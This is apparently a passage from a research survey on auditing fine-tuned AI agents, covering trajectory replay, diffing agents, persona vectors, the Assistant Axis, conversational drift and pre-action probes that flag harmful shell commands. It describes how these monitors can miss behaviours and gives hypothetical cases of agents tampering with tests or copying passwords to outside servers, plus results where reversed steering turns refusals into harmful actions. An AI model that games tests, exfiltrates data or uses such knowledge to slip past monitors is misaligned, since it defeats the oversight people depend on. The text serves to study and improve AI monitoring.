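Replay can put a model in a state it would never have reached by itself. Suppose F lies to a user at step 5 and defends the lie until step 40. When R processes this run, its context contains 35 steps of dishonesty presented as its own. R's score of 0.50 might then reflect what R would do in that position, or just that the text is about lying. If R would never have told the first lie, the score is weak evidence of how R behaves in ordinary use.

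Apart from chance, F's run differs from R's because F has different weights, so the path term also reflects fine-tuning. It measures the indirect effect, through the actions F took, while the weights term measures the direct effect when the text is held fixed. A large path term therefore doesn't rule out a problem with the fine-tuned model. It suggests that much of what the probe detects is in the transcript, where a careful reader might find it without a probe.

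Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, measured how far replay can mislead, although they used the probabilities that models assign to actions and not their activations. They wanted to know how much two agents' runs differ as a whole. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For whole runs, it equals a sum over steps:

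KL(F‖R) = average over F's own runs of Σₜ KL(π_F(·|cₜ₋₁) ‖ π_R(·|cₜ₋₁))

Here π_F and π_R are the next-action probabilities of models F and R. The average is over histories that F reaches by acting, so averaging over a fixed set of recorded histories only approximates it.

To test the approximation, the researchers had eight models solve 988 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, and then had every model score the actions in every run. Distances computed from the shared pool of runs ranked the 28 pairs of models almost correctly (rank correlation 0.95), but they were too large by a median factor of 7.5. That factor rose to 74 when the researchers added up the scores over a whole run before comparing models. Their bound on the error from mismatched histories grows in proportion to the maximum run length, or to its square if they add up the scores first. The guarantees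 cover only models that behave almost identically. These eight did not, though a lightly fine-tuned model and its reference might. Replay may therefore be more reliable for ranking which checkpoints changed most than for measuring how much they changed, and long runs need the most caution.

### How much fine-tuning changes the path

All this matters more when fine-tuning greatly changes the path an agent takes. In *3DCodeFactory*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 5,045 recorded runs of another agent that builds 3D scenes by writing code, looking at the result and revising it. They compared the original and fine-tuned models on the same benchmark with the same limits, and found a very large change in the path taken.

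| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median turns by the model | 85 | 160 |
| Median output tokens | 127,800 | 374,100 |
| Point in the run of the first visual check | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| Tool calls that inspect files | 18.0% | 26.9% |
| Tool calls that edit files | 12.0% | 21.6% |
| Tool calls that run code | 32.6% | 23.1% |

Turn 80 is near the end of a typical run before fine-tuning but only halfway through one afterwards. An auditor who compared average activations at turn 80 would be comparing a model that is finishing with one that is still building. Rescaling both runs to the same length doesn't solve this, because a fifth of the way through, the fine-tuned model has typically looked at a picture of its work and the reference model has not. Averages over whole runs are also hard to compare because the mix of actions has changed. Even the change in a single action depends on how it is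 measured. Code execution fell as a share of tool calls but rose from 48.4 to 84.0 executions per task.

None of this is a sign of misbehaviour, since the model's benchmark score rose from 53.0 to 70.1. Wang and colleagues studied a fine-tuned model over many steps but did not measure its internal activity. A probe applied to both sets of runs could have produced quite different averages even if the model's representation of each situation had stayed the same.

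Fine-tuning can change an agent's trajectory without making it longer. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 problems to answer questions with a search tool. One learned by imitating expert runs and the other by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes its rewarded attempts more likely. Each model then tried 100 test questions, 64 times each. Every question needed two searches, and the second depended on the result of the first.

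The reference model used an average of 40.1 different search sequences per question, compared with 45.5 for the RL model and 14.7 for the imitation model. Of the imitation model's sequences, 97.7% never appeared in the reference model's 64 runs on the same question, compared with 83.9% for the RL model. The reference model seldom repeated a sequence, so another 64 of its own runs would also have contained many new ones. Still, if the reference model replayed the imitation model's runs, it would nearly always be reading search sequences it had not produced in 64 attempts.

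In other cases two models take the same path and come to different conclusions. In an example from *Taxi*, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order and searched for the same pattern, but one called a database setting a vulnerability and the other called it a false positive. In general, pairs of models that disagreed about a flaw had investigated it almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. Comparing actions would not reveal such a difference until the last step. Replay would suit this case well because the two histories are nearly identical, so any internal difference would have to come mostly from the weights.

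### Where reinforcement learning makes a difference

An auditor with a limited budget has to choose which steps to compare, and the obvious choices may be poor ones. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took equal numbers of intermediate states from runs of a reference model, Qwen3-4B, and an RL-trained version of it. At each state they sampled 16 next actions from each model and scored them. Because both models faced the same history, this comparison is a behavioural version of the weights term.

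The RL model was better overall. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, it solved 72.4% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 61.6% for the reference model. But its individual actions were no better than the reference model's. In matched states, it chose the better action only 42.8% of the time on FrozenLake and 46.8% on a multi-turn coding task.

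The difference appeared when the researchers inserted a wrong action into the history and compared the models' next moves. The RL model did better in 65.7% of states on FrozenLake and 67.3% on the coding task. When both models continued from the same errors, the RL model succeeded 51.3% of the time on FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the reference model, and 38.5% of the time on the coding task, compared with 22.9%. The RL model also tended to fall behind early in a run and catch up later. With only a quarter of the usual number of turns, its advantage on FrozenLake disappeared.

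So the gains came mainly from recovering from errors and staying on task in long runs. An auditor who replayed only the first few steps, or only runs without errors, could conclude that RL had changed very little. These experiments concern skill rather than hidden dispositions, but a disposition might also appear only at certain points in a run. For instance, a model that learned to tamper with tests after repeated failures might look normal until it had failed several times. The sampled histories should therefore include errors, refused permissions and late steps.

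Zhu and colleagues also replayed successful runs on a set of command-line tasks through both models, again using probabilities rather than activations. The reference model gave the RL model's individual actions about as much probability as many of its own, but small differences added up over a whole run. The log of the ratio of the RL model's probability to the reference model's reached about 228 on the RL model's successful runs. Surprisingly, it was also positive, at about 26, on the reference model's successful runs. The average over all of the reference model's runs could not be positive, because a model's own distribution fits its output best. RL therefore seems to have made the reference model's successful kind of run more likely, as well as adding something new. Both figures include the models' written reasoning, so they do not measure a change in actions alone.

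### Swapping paths, and the missing experiment

Zhai and colleagues ran something close to the four-cell design, measuring accuracy. They took the searches and results from each model's first successful run on a question, removed the reasoning, and gave them to either the reference model or the RL model to write the final answer. Swapping in the RL model as the writer raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and swapping in its searches raised it by 1.8 points.

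They interpret this as a slight tilt towards better searching. But there were only about 80 questions, and they put the noise at around 4 points, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Another measurement suggests to them that RL mostly changed how the model used what it found, because the reference model predicted the RL model's reasoning less accurately than its search queries. But prose may simply be less predictable than search queries, whoever writes it. Using only successful runs also excludes cases in which a bad search led to a wrong answer, and these could be where the path matters most.

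Other researchers compare whole trajectories using only the agents' behavior. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), for example, separately measures how similarly models phrase their replies and how similarly they choose, order and reuse tools. A search of the literature up to November 2026 found no published model diff that compares the activations of a fine-tuned agent and its reference model over whole trajectories, with or without replay.

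*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment found. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call tools, using crosscoders that reserve some features for each model. Strengthening one of the RL model's reserved features raised the share of replies that named a valid tool by 65 percentage points. This was the best result from many settings, each tested on 40 prompts. An ordinary crosscoder with no reserved features did about as well, but needed 33 features to reach its peak.

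The features that best distinguished tool use from general text mostly detected the template of a tool call, such as its special tags, rather than a broader concept of tool use. For an auditor, that would be a shallow finding, like learning the topic of a fine-tuning dataset but not what is wrong with it. Shportko and colleagues trained the crosscoders on web text and instruction-output pairs, and scored single replies of up to 200 tokens. They therefore measured the internals of a fine-tuned model, but never gave it the result of a tool call to continue from.

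### Agents that search for differences

Replay requires first finding trajectories in which the models differ. Earlier methods gave both models a fixed list of prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed, and grouped the descriptions into general hypotheses. A fixed list will probably miss a behaviour with a rare trigger.

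Google DeepMind's interpretability team replaced the list with a "diffing agent", a language model that writes its own prompts. It starts from one of fifty ordinary requests and has ten rounds to explore. In each round it can send prompts to both models and get up to five answers per prompt from each. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, look for a consistent difference, try to disprove it on new prompts, and then state the difference and when it occurs. It may also report that it found nothing. It has access to the models' answers but not their reasoning or activations.

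The team first applied the method to pairs of Gemini models. They found, for instance, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-helpline numbers when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne. Findings like these held up in spot checks, but another model had selected them as the most interesting, so they don't show how reliable a typical finding is.

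For a stricter test, the team gave the agent two identical models. It rarely reported a difference, but it did sometimes. Then the team created known differences by secretly giving one model an instruction, such as "reply in French", only when a prompt met some condition. This kept the instruction from affecting other answers. The agent often worked out the rule at least partly. For example, when the condition was a prompt of under 30 words, it reported that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters.

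The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one case the condition was a spelling mistake. None of the fifty starting prompts contained one, and the agent instead reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?". This weakness would matter more in long runs, where a condition might involve several earlier turns instead of one prompt.

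Having two models to compare did help. When the team tried subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or a different indentation style in code, the diffing agent almost always did better than a similar agent with access to only one model. This makes sense, because an agent can't tell that answers have become 10% longer without knowing how long they were before.

The agent failed its one test on a fine-tuned model organism, a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. It found that this model gave shorter answers, used less formatting and no longer mentioned that it was an AI in safety-critical conversations, but it never found the assumption about gender. The team attributes this to side effects of the organism's training, which were easier to notice than the intended behaviour. That may be right, but real fine-tuning also causes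 many harmless changes, and an auditor has to find the important one among them. The black-box agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which could also question both models, usually failed too.

The diffing agent also doesn't hold conversations with the models. According to its instructions, the models "do not retain history", so every prompt starts a new conversation, and the agent's ten rounds are steps in its own investigation. It could not have discovered that a model gives in after a third objection unless it wrote the whole exchange into one prompt. Anthropic describes the AuditBench investigator as able to hold multi-turn conversations, but with only one model at a time.

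Questioning two models in this way is harder than questioning one. Once their answers differ, the agent must either send both models the same next message, which may not make sense in one of the conversations, or adapt the message to each, in which case they are no longer answering the same question. The agent could avoid this choice by copying one model's conversation into the other's context, as replay does, but then it would be questioning the second model about answers that model never gave.

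## Following a model's persona through a conversation

Model diffs and diffing agents search for whatever fine-tuning changed. An auditor who already suspects a trait, such as flattery, can instead look for the direction that represents it in the model's activations and measure how far each reply's activations lie along that direction. This gives one number per turn, which is easy to follow through a long conversation, provided that a given value indicates the same degree of the trait in the last turn as in the first.

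### From contrasting replies to one score per turn

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make up facts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the recipe. Researchers write some system prompts, or standing instructions, that encourage the trait and others that just ask the model to be helpful. The model answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and a second model judges whether each answer is coherent and shows the trait. After filtering the answers, the researchers average the residual-stream activations over all the tokens of each answer and subtract:

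v = mean(h | trait expressed) − mean(h | trait not expressed)

If both sides answer the same questions, the subject matter should mostly cancel out. To score a later reply, the researchers project its activations onto v, which means measuring how far they extend in that direction:

s(t) = average of h · v / ‖v‖ over the tokens of the reply at turn t

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 5) with the trait and (0, 1) without it. The difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A reply with an average activation of (2, 1) scores (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2.0, and a later one with (4, 3) scores 4.8, so the model has moved 2.8 units towards the trait during the conversation. Whether that is a large shift depends on how much the scores of ordinary replies vary. Averaging can also hide a single flattering sentence in a long, neutral answer.

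An auditor can probably build a persona's direction in the reference model and use it in the fine-tuned one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining that still largely worked for steering the finished chat model. A short fine-tuning run should disturb them less than the rest of that model's training did. But the study also found that different ways of eliciting a persona emphasised different facets of it, so two auditors measuring "sycophancy" may be measuring somewhat different things.

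### Predicting what a dataset will do

Persona vectors can also help before any fine-tuning takes place. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that the vectors can identify training data that will give a model a particular persona. The reasoning is that fine-tuning teaches a model to write answers like those in the dataset. If these lie further along the sycophancy direction than the answers the model would have given by itself, training will probably push it that way. An auditor can therefore compute

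average over training prompts of [s(dataset's answer) − s(model's own answer)]

without training anything. Subtracting the model's own answers matters because some prompts elicit flattery from any model, and those would otherwise make a harmless dataset look suspicious.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues also found that persona vectors predicted the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. Adding activation along the direction induced misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. This work measures the internals of fine-tuned models, but it uses answers to separate questions rather than long conversations.

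### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector is useful only if the auditor knows which trait to look for. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured something more general: how far a model has moved from the helpful assistant it plays by default.

The researchers used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model helped them write 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost and leviathan, and five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, producing 1,200 answers, or "rollouts", per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether they fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. For each role, the researchers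 averaged the middle-layer activations separately for the first two groups, which produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Gemma, 4 components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. When the models answered the same questions without a role, their average activation was almost at the consultants' end of this component, but not close to either end of the others.

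The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simple subtraction:

a = mean(default answers) − mean(vectors of fully played roles)

A high projection onto the direction *a* means that the model is close to its default persona. This direction resembles the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction). Lu and colleagues recommend computing *a* by subtraction instead of using the first component, because that component can represent something else in another model, as it did in Llama 3.1 70B.

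Steering models towards the Assistant end of the axis made them more resistant to jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character. Steering them the other way made them more willing to claim a human name and life story, and extreme steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. So the axis affects behaviour as well as describing it. But in ordinary chats, all the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the text's topic and style.

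### Drift depends on what the user says

Lu and colleagues had a frontier model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The subjects were coding, writing, personal problems people might take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. They invented five users for each subject and gave each user twenty topics, for a total of 100 conversations per subject. They ran these with three different models as the user, in case one behaved oddly.

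The three tested models mostly stayed near their default persona in coding and writing conversations, although Gemma drifted somewhat in writing. All three moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy conversations. The averages for late turns include only conversations that lasted that long, so a small part of any trend could come from shorter conversations dropping out of the average.

Another result suggests that a model's position on the axis depends more on the latest user message than on the slow build-up implied by the word "drift". The researchers converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used only these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous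 reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant end, while emotional confessions, demands for a particular authorial voice and questions about what the model experiences moved them away.

These messages came from all four subjects, so part of the accuracy may only reflect the difference between a coding question and a confession. The messages also depended on the conversation so far, since the simulated user was responding to the model. Still, a score that falls over ten turns may only mean that the user's questions became more personal. In one conversation the score rose instead. It was low at first, when the user told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading tips, and returned to the default range after several ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request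 about obtaining a fake passport in half of its attempts.

### From drift to harm, and a limit on drift

A model can become less like its default assistant without becoming dangerous. To test how often the two go together, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an innocent question in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions. The lower the model's position on the axis in the first turn, meaning the less like the Assistant it was, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation (the squared correlations). The role itself also mattered. A model playing a demon answered more harmful questions than one playing an angel, although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

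The researchers also tried to keep models from drifting. Their method, activation capping, leaves an activation alone unless its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ, in which case it raises the projection to τ. If v is the axis scaled to length 1,

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, an activation with a projection of 7 does not change, because the minimum is 0. An activation h with a projection of 2 becomes h + 3v, which has a projection of 5. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which is close to the Assistant's usual position. They applied the cap at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

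Capping cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so after a cut of that size they would still work roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The researchers selected the best settings using these same evaluations, and stronger settings reduced capabilities. None of the four capability tests involves fiction, role-play or long tool-using tasks, where a cap on persona seems most likely to interfere.

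They then re-ran a few conversations that had gone badly, keeping the user's messages but capping the model's activations. In the original conversations, Qwen had called an increasingly deluded user a pioneer, and Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped models answered more cautiously and encouraged the user to seek help or company. A re-run like this is a useful way for an auditor to test whether the activations caused the behavior, but a few chosen examples cannot show how often capping works.

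The study has many turns and an internal measurement, which are two of the three conditions for a relevant experiment. But it used standard instruct models rather than versions whose fine-tuning was under audit. It also left out models trained to reason at length and ran Qwen with thinking mode off.

### Why stable coding chats say little about coding agents

The flat lines in the coding conversations don't establish that coding is a safe use, because in those conversations a simulated user asked for help and the model only replied. It had no files to edit or commands to run. Most of what a coding agent reads is the output of its own tools. If a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, results for polite technical questions may not carry over to error logs or to a web page with hidden instructions.

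The axis measures resemblance to an assistant, and a harmful agent can resemble one closely. The script-writing agent from the first section could copy passwords to an outside server while sounding calm and methodical. In Qwen, hackers, spies and saboteurs stood out on the third principal component, at the opposite end from caregivers and counsellors. A monitor that followed only the main axis might therefore miss a shift towards personas such as the hacker or spy.

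Other evidence suggests that long coding sessions do affect models. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents. The researchers gave a model a session's history up to various points and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge model rated the answer from 0 (not assistant-like) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. On one long session, the difference between the two ratings, called the drift gap, was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models.

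Qwen 3 32B, one of Lu and colleagues' three models, had an average gap of 0.47, with a positive gap in all 57 sessions. The two results are compatible, because Lu and colleagues measured activations during coding replies, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. Naming a favourite language is also harmless in itself. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the model Ding and colleagues tested on the whole corpus, five judges disagreed even on whether the effect was positive or negative.

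Ding and colleagues also tried steering Qwen back along the Assistant Axis. The projection recovered, but the ratings fell by 0.24 points. They tested only three steering strengths plus an unsteered baseline, at a single layer, and did not check whether steering had damaged the quality of the text. The evidence is thin, but it is another reason to check what the model does and not rely on the projection alone.

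### When models talk to each other

A simulated user is usually a language model too, and it may influence the model it is meant to test. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied whether conversations settle into "attractors", stable patterns of behaviour that recur whatever the topic. They had pairs of models, either two copies of one model or two different models, debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns.

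They measured text rather than activations, converting each response to an embedding and subtracting the average embedding for its topic. This kept debates about gun control and school uniforms from looking different merely because of their subjects. Pairs of copies of the same model started in a similar region to other pairs, then moved towards an area characteristic of that model. This also happened when the roles were neutral instead of opposing, and repeats with different random seeds ended in similar areas.

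One of their statistics is weaker evidence of separation than the repeated runs. They divide the average squared distance between a model's final responses and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final responses, and take a value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance between two groups includes the scatter within both, so the value can never be below 1. Two completely overlapping groups with equal spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

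When different models debated, they moved towards each other, but not equally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Ko and Geiping also cite an earlier Anthropic finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 progressed from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. This may have happened because each copy responded with a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies.

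An auditor who compares a fine-tuned model with its reference should therefore test both with the same set of simulated users, preferably more than one. Conversations between two copies of the fine-tuned model might also amplify a disposition otherwise too weak to notice. Ko and Geiping did not test this, since they studied ordinary models.

### Drift in deliberately fine-tuned models

Several studies follow personas in deliberately fine-tuned models, but in most of them "drift" means change during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) measured how far models had moved along seven trait directions at successive checkpoints. A single combination of the seven accounted for about 79% of the variation across 48 measurements, and adding three more datasets hardly changed it. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter,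 the shift reached its full size within ten training steps. After that, its size no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that internal drift rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and that the misbehaviour was sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Auditors should therefore hesitate to read a shift in activations as a sign of misalignment unless they also find the misbehaviour.

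An auditor who follows only the Assistant Axis could also underestimate emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a direction that carries this misalignment. Its cosine similarity to the default Assistant direction is 0.565, so the two share about a third of their variation. When the researchers removed only the part of the misalignment direction that does not overlap with the Assistant direction, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. This misalignment therefore involved more than a move away from the Assistant.

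*Point of Order* (2025), by contrast, followed fine-tuned models over many turns. It trained models to imitate the participants in civic deliberations and tested whether a classifier could still tell who was speaking late in a simulated meeting. The average change in the classifier's accuracy between early and late turns was 0.128 for models that had only a prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, perhaps because the growing transcript looked more like their training data. A hidden trait could strengthen in the same way, in which case a short test would underestimate it. The study measured only text, and no published study appears to have followed a persona direction over many turns in a deliberately fine-tuned model.

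### Does the direction mean the same thing at turn 20?

Lu and colleagues built their axis from single replies, and their conversations ended by turn 15. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a direction keeps its meaning. Information that a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This happened to information relevant to the conversation, while the representations of generic facts mostly stayed the same. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. If the Assistant Axis behaves similarly, a falling score might mean either that the model has left its default persona or that the activations for the same persona have changed.

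A researcher could distinguish these by rebuilding the axis late in a conversation. They would make two copies of the history at turn 20, ask the model to take on a role in one and answer normally in the other, and repeat this over many histories and roles. The new direction should be close to the original. The original should still separate the two sets of replies with a high AUROC, and steering with it should have its usual effect.

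Even if the direction passes, a change in score could have causes other than a lasting change of persona, and each of those causes needs its own comparison.

| Possible cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The latest message | Replies to the same neutral question, asked in separate copies of the conversation at several turns |
| Length | The same question after meaningless filler with as many words and turns |
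| Topic | The same topic raised at turn 1 and at turn 20 |
| The user's tone | The same requests in calm and in distressed wording |
| The order of events | The original history and a shuffled version |

Researchers have already made some of these comparisons using text. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) asked simulated speakers the same questions before and during a conversation, and measured how far their answers drifted. The answers drifted less when the program labelled each earlier message as the speaker's own or its partner's, with no other change. An auditor should therefore also keep the format of the conversation history constant.

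Ding and colleagues found that shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted answers about as much as the original session, but meaningless text did not. The shift was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. So in their data, the kind of content mattered more than its length or the exact order of events. The effect of tone is harder to judge, because Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations differed from their coding ones in both topic and tone.

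An auditor can remove many of these effects at once by replaying the same conversation through the fine-tuned model F and its reference R, and comparing how far each one drifts:

[s_F(20) − s_F(1)] − [s_R(20) − s_R(1)]

If F falls from 12 to 5 and R from 11 to 6, the result is −7 − (−5) = −2. Most of F's fall would then have happened without the fine-tuning. The subtraction removes the effects of topic, length and tone to the extent that they affect both models equally, along with any change in the direction's meaning that the two models share. It also removes the initial difference between 12 and 11, so a trait that is present from the first turn and never changes would give a result of zero. To detect such a trait, the auditor also has to compare the two models' scores at turn 1.

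## Reading an agent's state before it acts

A persona score describes a reply the model has already written, which may be too late for an agent that can delete files or send emails. A pre-action probe reads the activation after the model has processed the history but before it begins its next response. At step t, this activation is zₜ, taken at a chosen layer for the last token of the history cₜ₋₁. The probe converts zₜ into a score, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the program can stop the agent before it takes its next action. The probe can predict either that action, aₜ, or a later one, such as aₜ₊₁.

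Any such probe is limited because the history fixes the activation, but models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model would send a harmful command in three out of ten attempts from the same history. All ten attempts have the same zₜ, so the best possible score is 0.3, and no threshold can separate the three harmful attempts from the rest. Many agents also write some reasoning before each command, which a probe that reads the end of the history can't take into account.

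### Choosing the layer, token and label

Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. They should choose it using data that is not in the final test, because the best of thirty probes will score well partly by luck. Luo and colleagues compared layers on their test tasks and reported the best results, so their accuracy figures are probably slightly too high. Their probes worked best between layers 12 and 17, in the early to middle part of each network.

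Researchers usually read activations at the last token, but some average (or "pool") them over several tokens. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to any single token, but it can dilute a brief signal. In an average over a run of 10,000 tokens, a harmful command of 20 tokens gets only 0.2% of the weight.

The choice of label matters most, because the probe learns whatever best separates the labelled examples. A label can describe the next action, the tool it uses or the outcome of the whole run. If every harmful example comes from a malicious task and every harmless one from an innocent task, a probe can score perfectly by recognising the task alone.

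### Catching harmful shell commands

Luo and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as command-line agents on 194 tasks in isolated containers. The tasks included 98 malicious ones, such as stealing data or gaining extra privileges, and 96 benign ones. They labeled the agents' steps using keyword rules and two frontier models, and human reviewers corrected the labels. A step counted as harmful only if the step itself performed, wrote or triggered an unsafe operation.

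The researchers added "counterfactual benign pairs", harmless steps that resemble malicious commands, to stop the probe from memorising the syntax of attacks. They also split the tasks 6:4 between training and testing, so no task supplied steps to both.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful test steps | 241 | 78 | 14 |
| Harmless test steps | 228 | 158 | 72 |
| Probe's accuracy | 99.15% | 97.46% | 95.35% |
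| Best other monitor's accuracy | 96.16% | 94.92% | 89.53% |
| Harmful steps missed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The probe's accuracy averages 97.32%. The paper does not list the misses and false alarms, but they can be calculated from the accuracy, step counts and F1 scores (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine). The calculated false-alarm rates are between 0.9% and 4.2% per step, so false alarms would add up over a long run. The other monitors, specialised guard models and language models acting as judges, read only text.

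### Did the probe anticipate harm?

Luo and colleagues also report up to 96.77% accuracy at "look-ahead" detection. They ran the same probe on the step immediately before each harmful step in the test tasks. It raised an alarm on 30 of Qwen's 31 such steps and 12 of Llama's 13. Gemma had no such steps, because it tended to attempt the whole attack at once.

Every step in these sets precedes a harmful one, so the figure is a detection rate, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The researchers called it recall when they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which gave averages of 89.68% for Qwen and 96.92% for Llama. The rate means little by itself, as the results for the language-model judges show. GPT-4o flagged 87% of Qwen's look-ahead steps but classified only 68% of the current steps correctly. Gemini 3 Pro classified 90% of the current steps correctly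 but flagged only 35% of the look-ahead steps.

The paper gives no matching false-alarm rate. To calculate one, the researchers would have to run the probe on steps that do not precede a harmful one, including steps from malicious tasks. The false alarms in the table are only a partial substitute because, according to the paper, the current-step examples from malicious tasks were either harmful steps or refusals, so they did not include harmless preparation such as listing the files in a directory. A probe that raised an alarm whenever an agent was working on a malicious task and had not refused could therefore do well on both tests without anticipating harmful steps.

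The probe does seem to detect more than whether a task is malicious, though. The test runs included 27 clear refusals by Gemma and 16 by Llama, all in response to malicious tasks. The probe raised only three false alarms for Gemma and two for Llama, so it must have classified nearly all of these refusals correctly before the model wrote them. Some of the histories may have contained an earlier refusal, which would have made this easier. Luo and colleagues call the look-ahead result preliminary, which seems right.

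### Steering the agent away from harm

When the probe raises an alarm, *Agent MechSuits* also changes the model's activations. It finds the ten numbers in the activation for which the probe's "harmful" and "benign" weights differ most, then adds the same amount, α, to each of them at every input token. Another language model tries different values of α, rates the resulting actions for safety and usefulness, and keeps the best one. It usually needs about eight attempts.

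The attack success rate fell from an average of 85.99% to 13.36%. However, the system makes eight attempts and keeps the safest, which would help even if its steering were poor. When the researchers steered in a random direction but kept this search, attack success fell from 73.8% to 40.0% in Llama and from 91.3% to 30.4% in Qwen. Using the probe's ten numbers instead lowered it further, to 16.7% and 4.35%, so the choice of what to steer accounts for only part of the improvement.

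Steering also damaged the output. On average, 18.54% of steered responses got stuck in a loop or broke off mid-sentence, compared with 2.24% before steering. Agents still completed 91% to 96% of the benign tasks they had previously managed, perhaps because the probe seldom triggered steering on those.

Reversing the steering gives better evidence that these ten numbers affect refusal, because the researchers used a fixed α instead of searching for one that worked. The reversed steering turned all 16 of Llama's refusals and 63% of Gemma's 27 into harmful actions.

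### Does the agent need a tool?

Other probes predict how an agent will use its tools. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained two probes on recorded multi-step runs, using activations from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether that tool is low, medium or high risk. Tatsat and Shater averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action and converted them into SAE features, so that an auditor could see which features had caused a warning. They also trained probes on the raw activations for comparison.

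| Accuracy | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool need, SAE features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool need, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Tool risk, SAE features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool risk, raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Tool risk, always guessing "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

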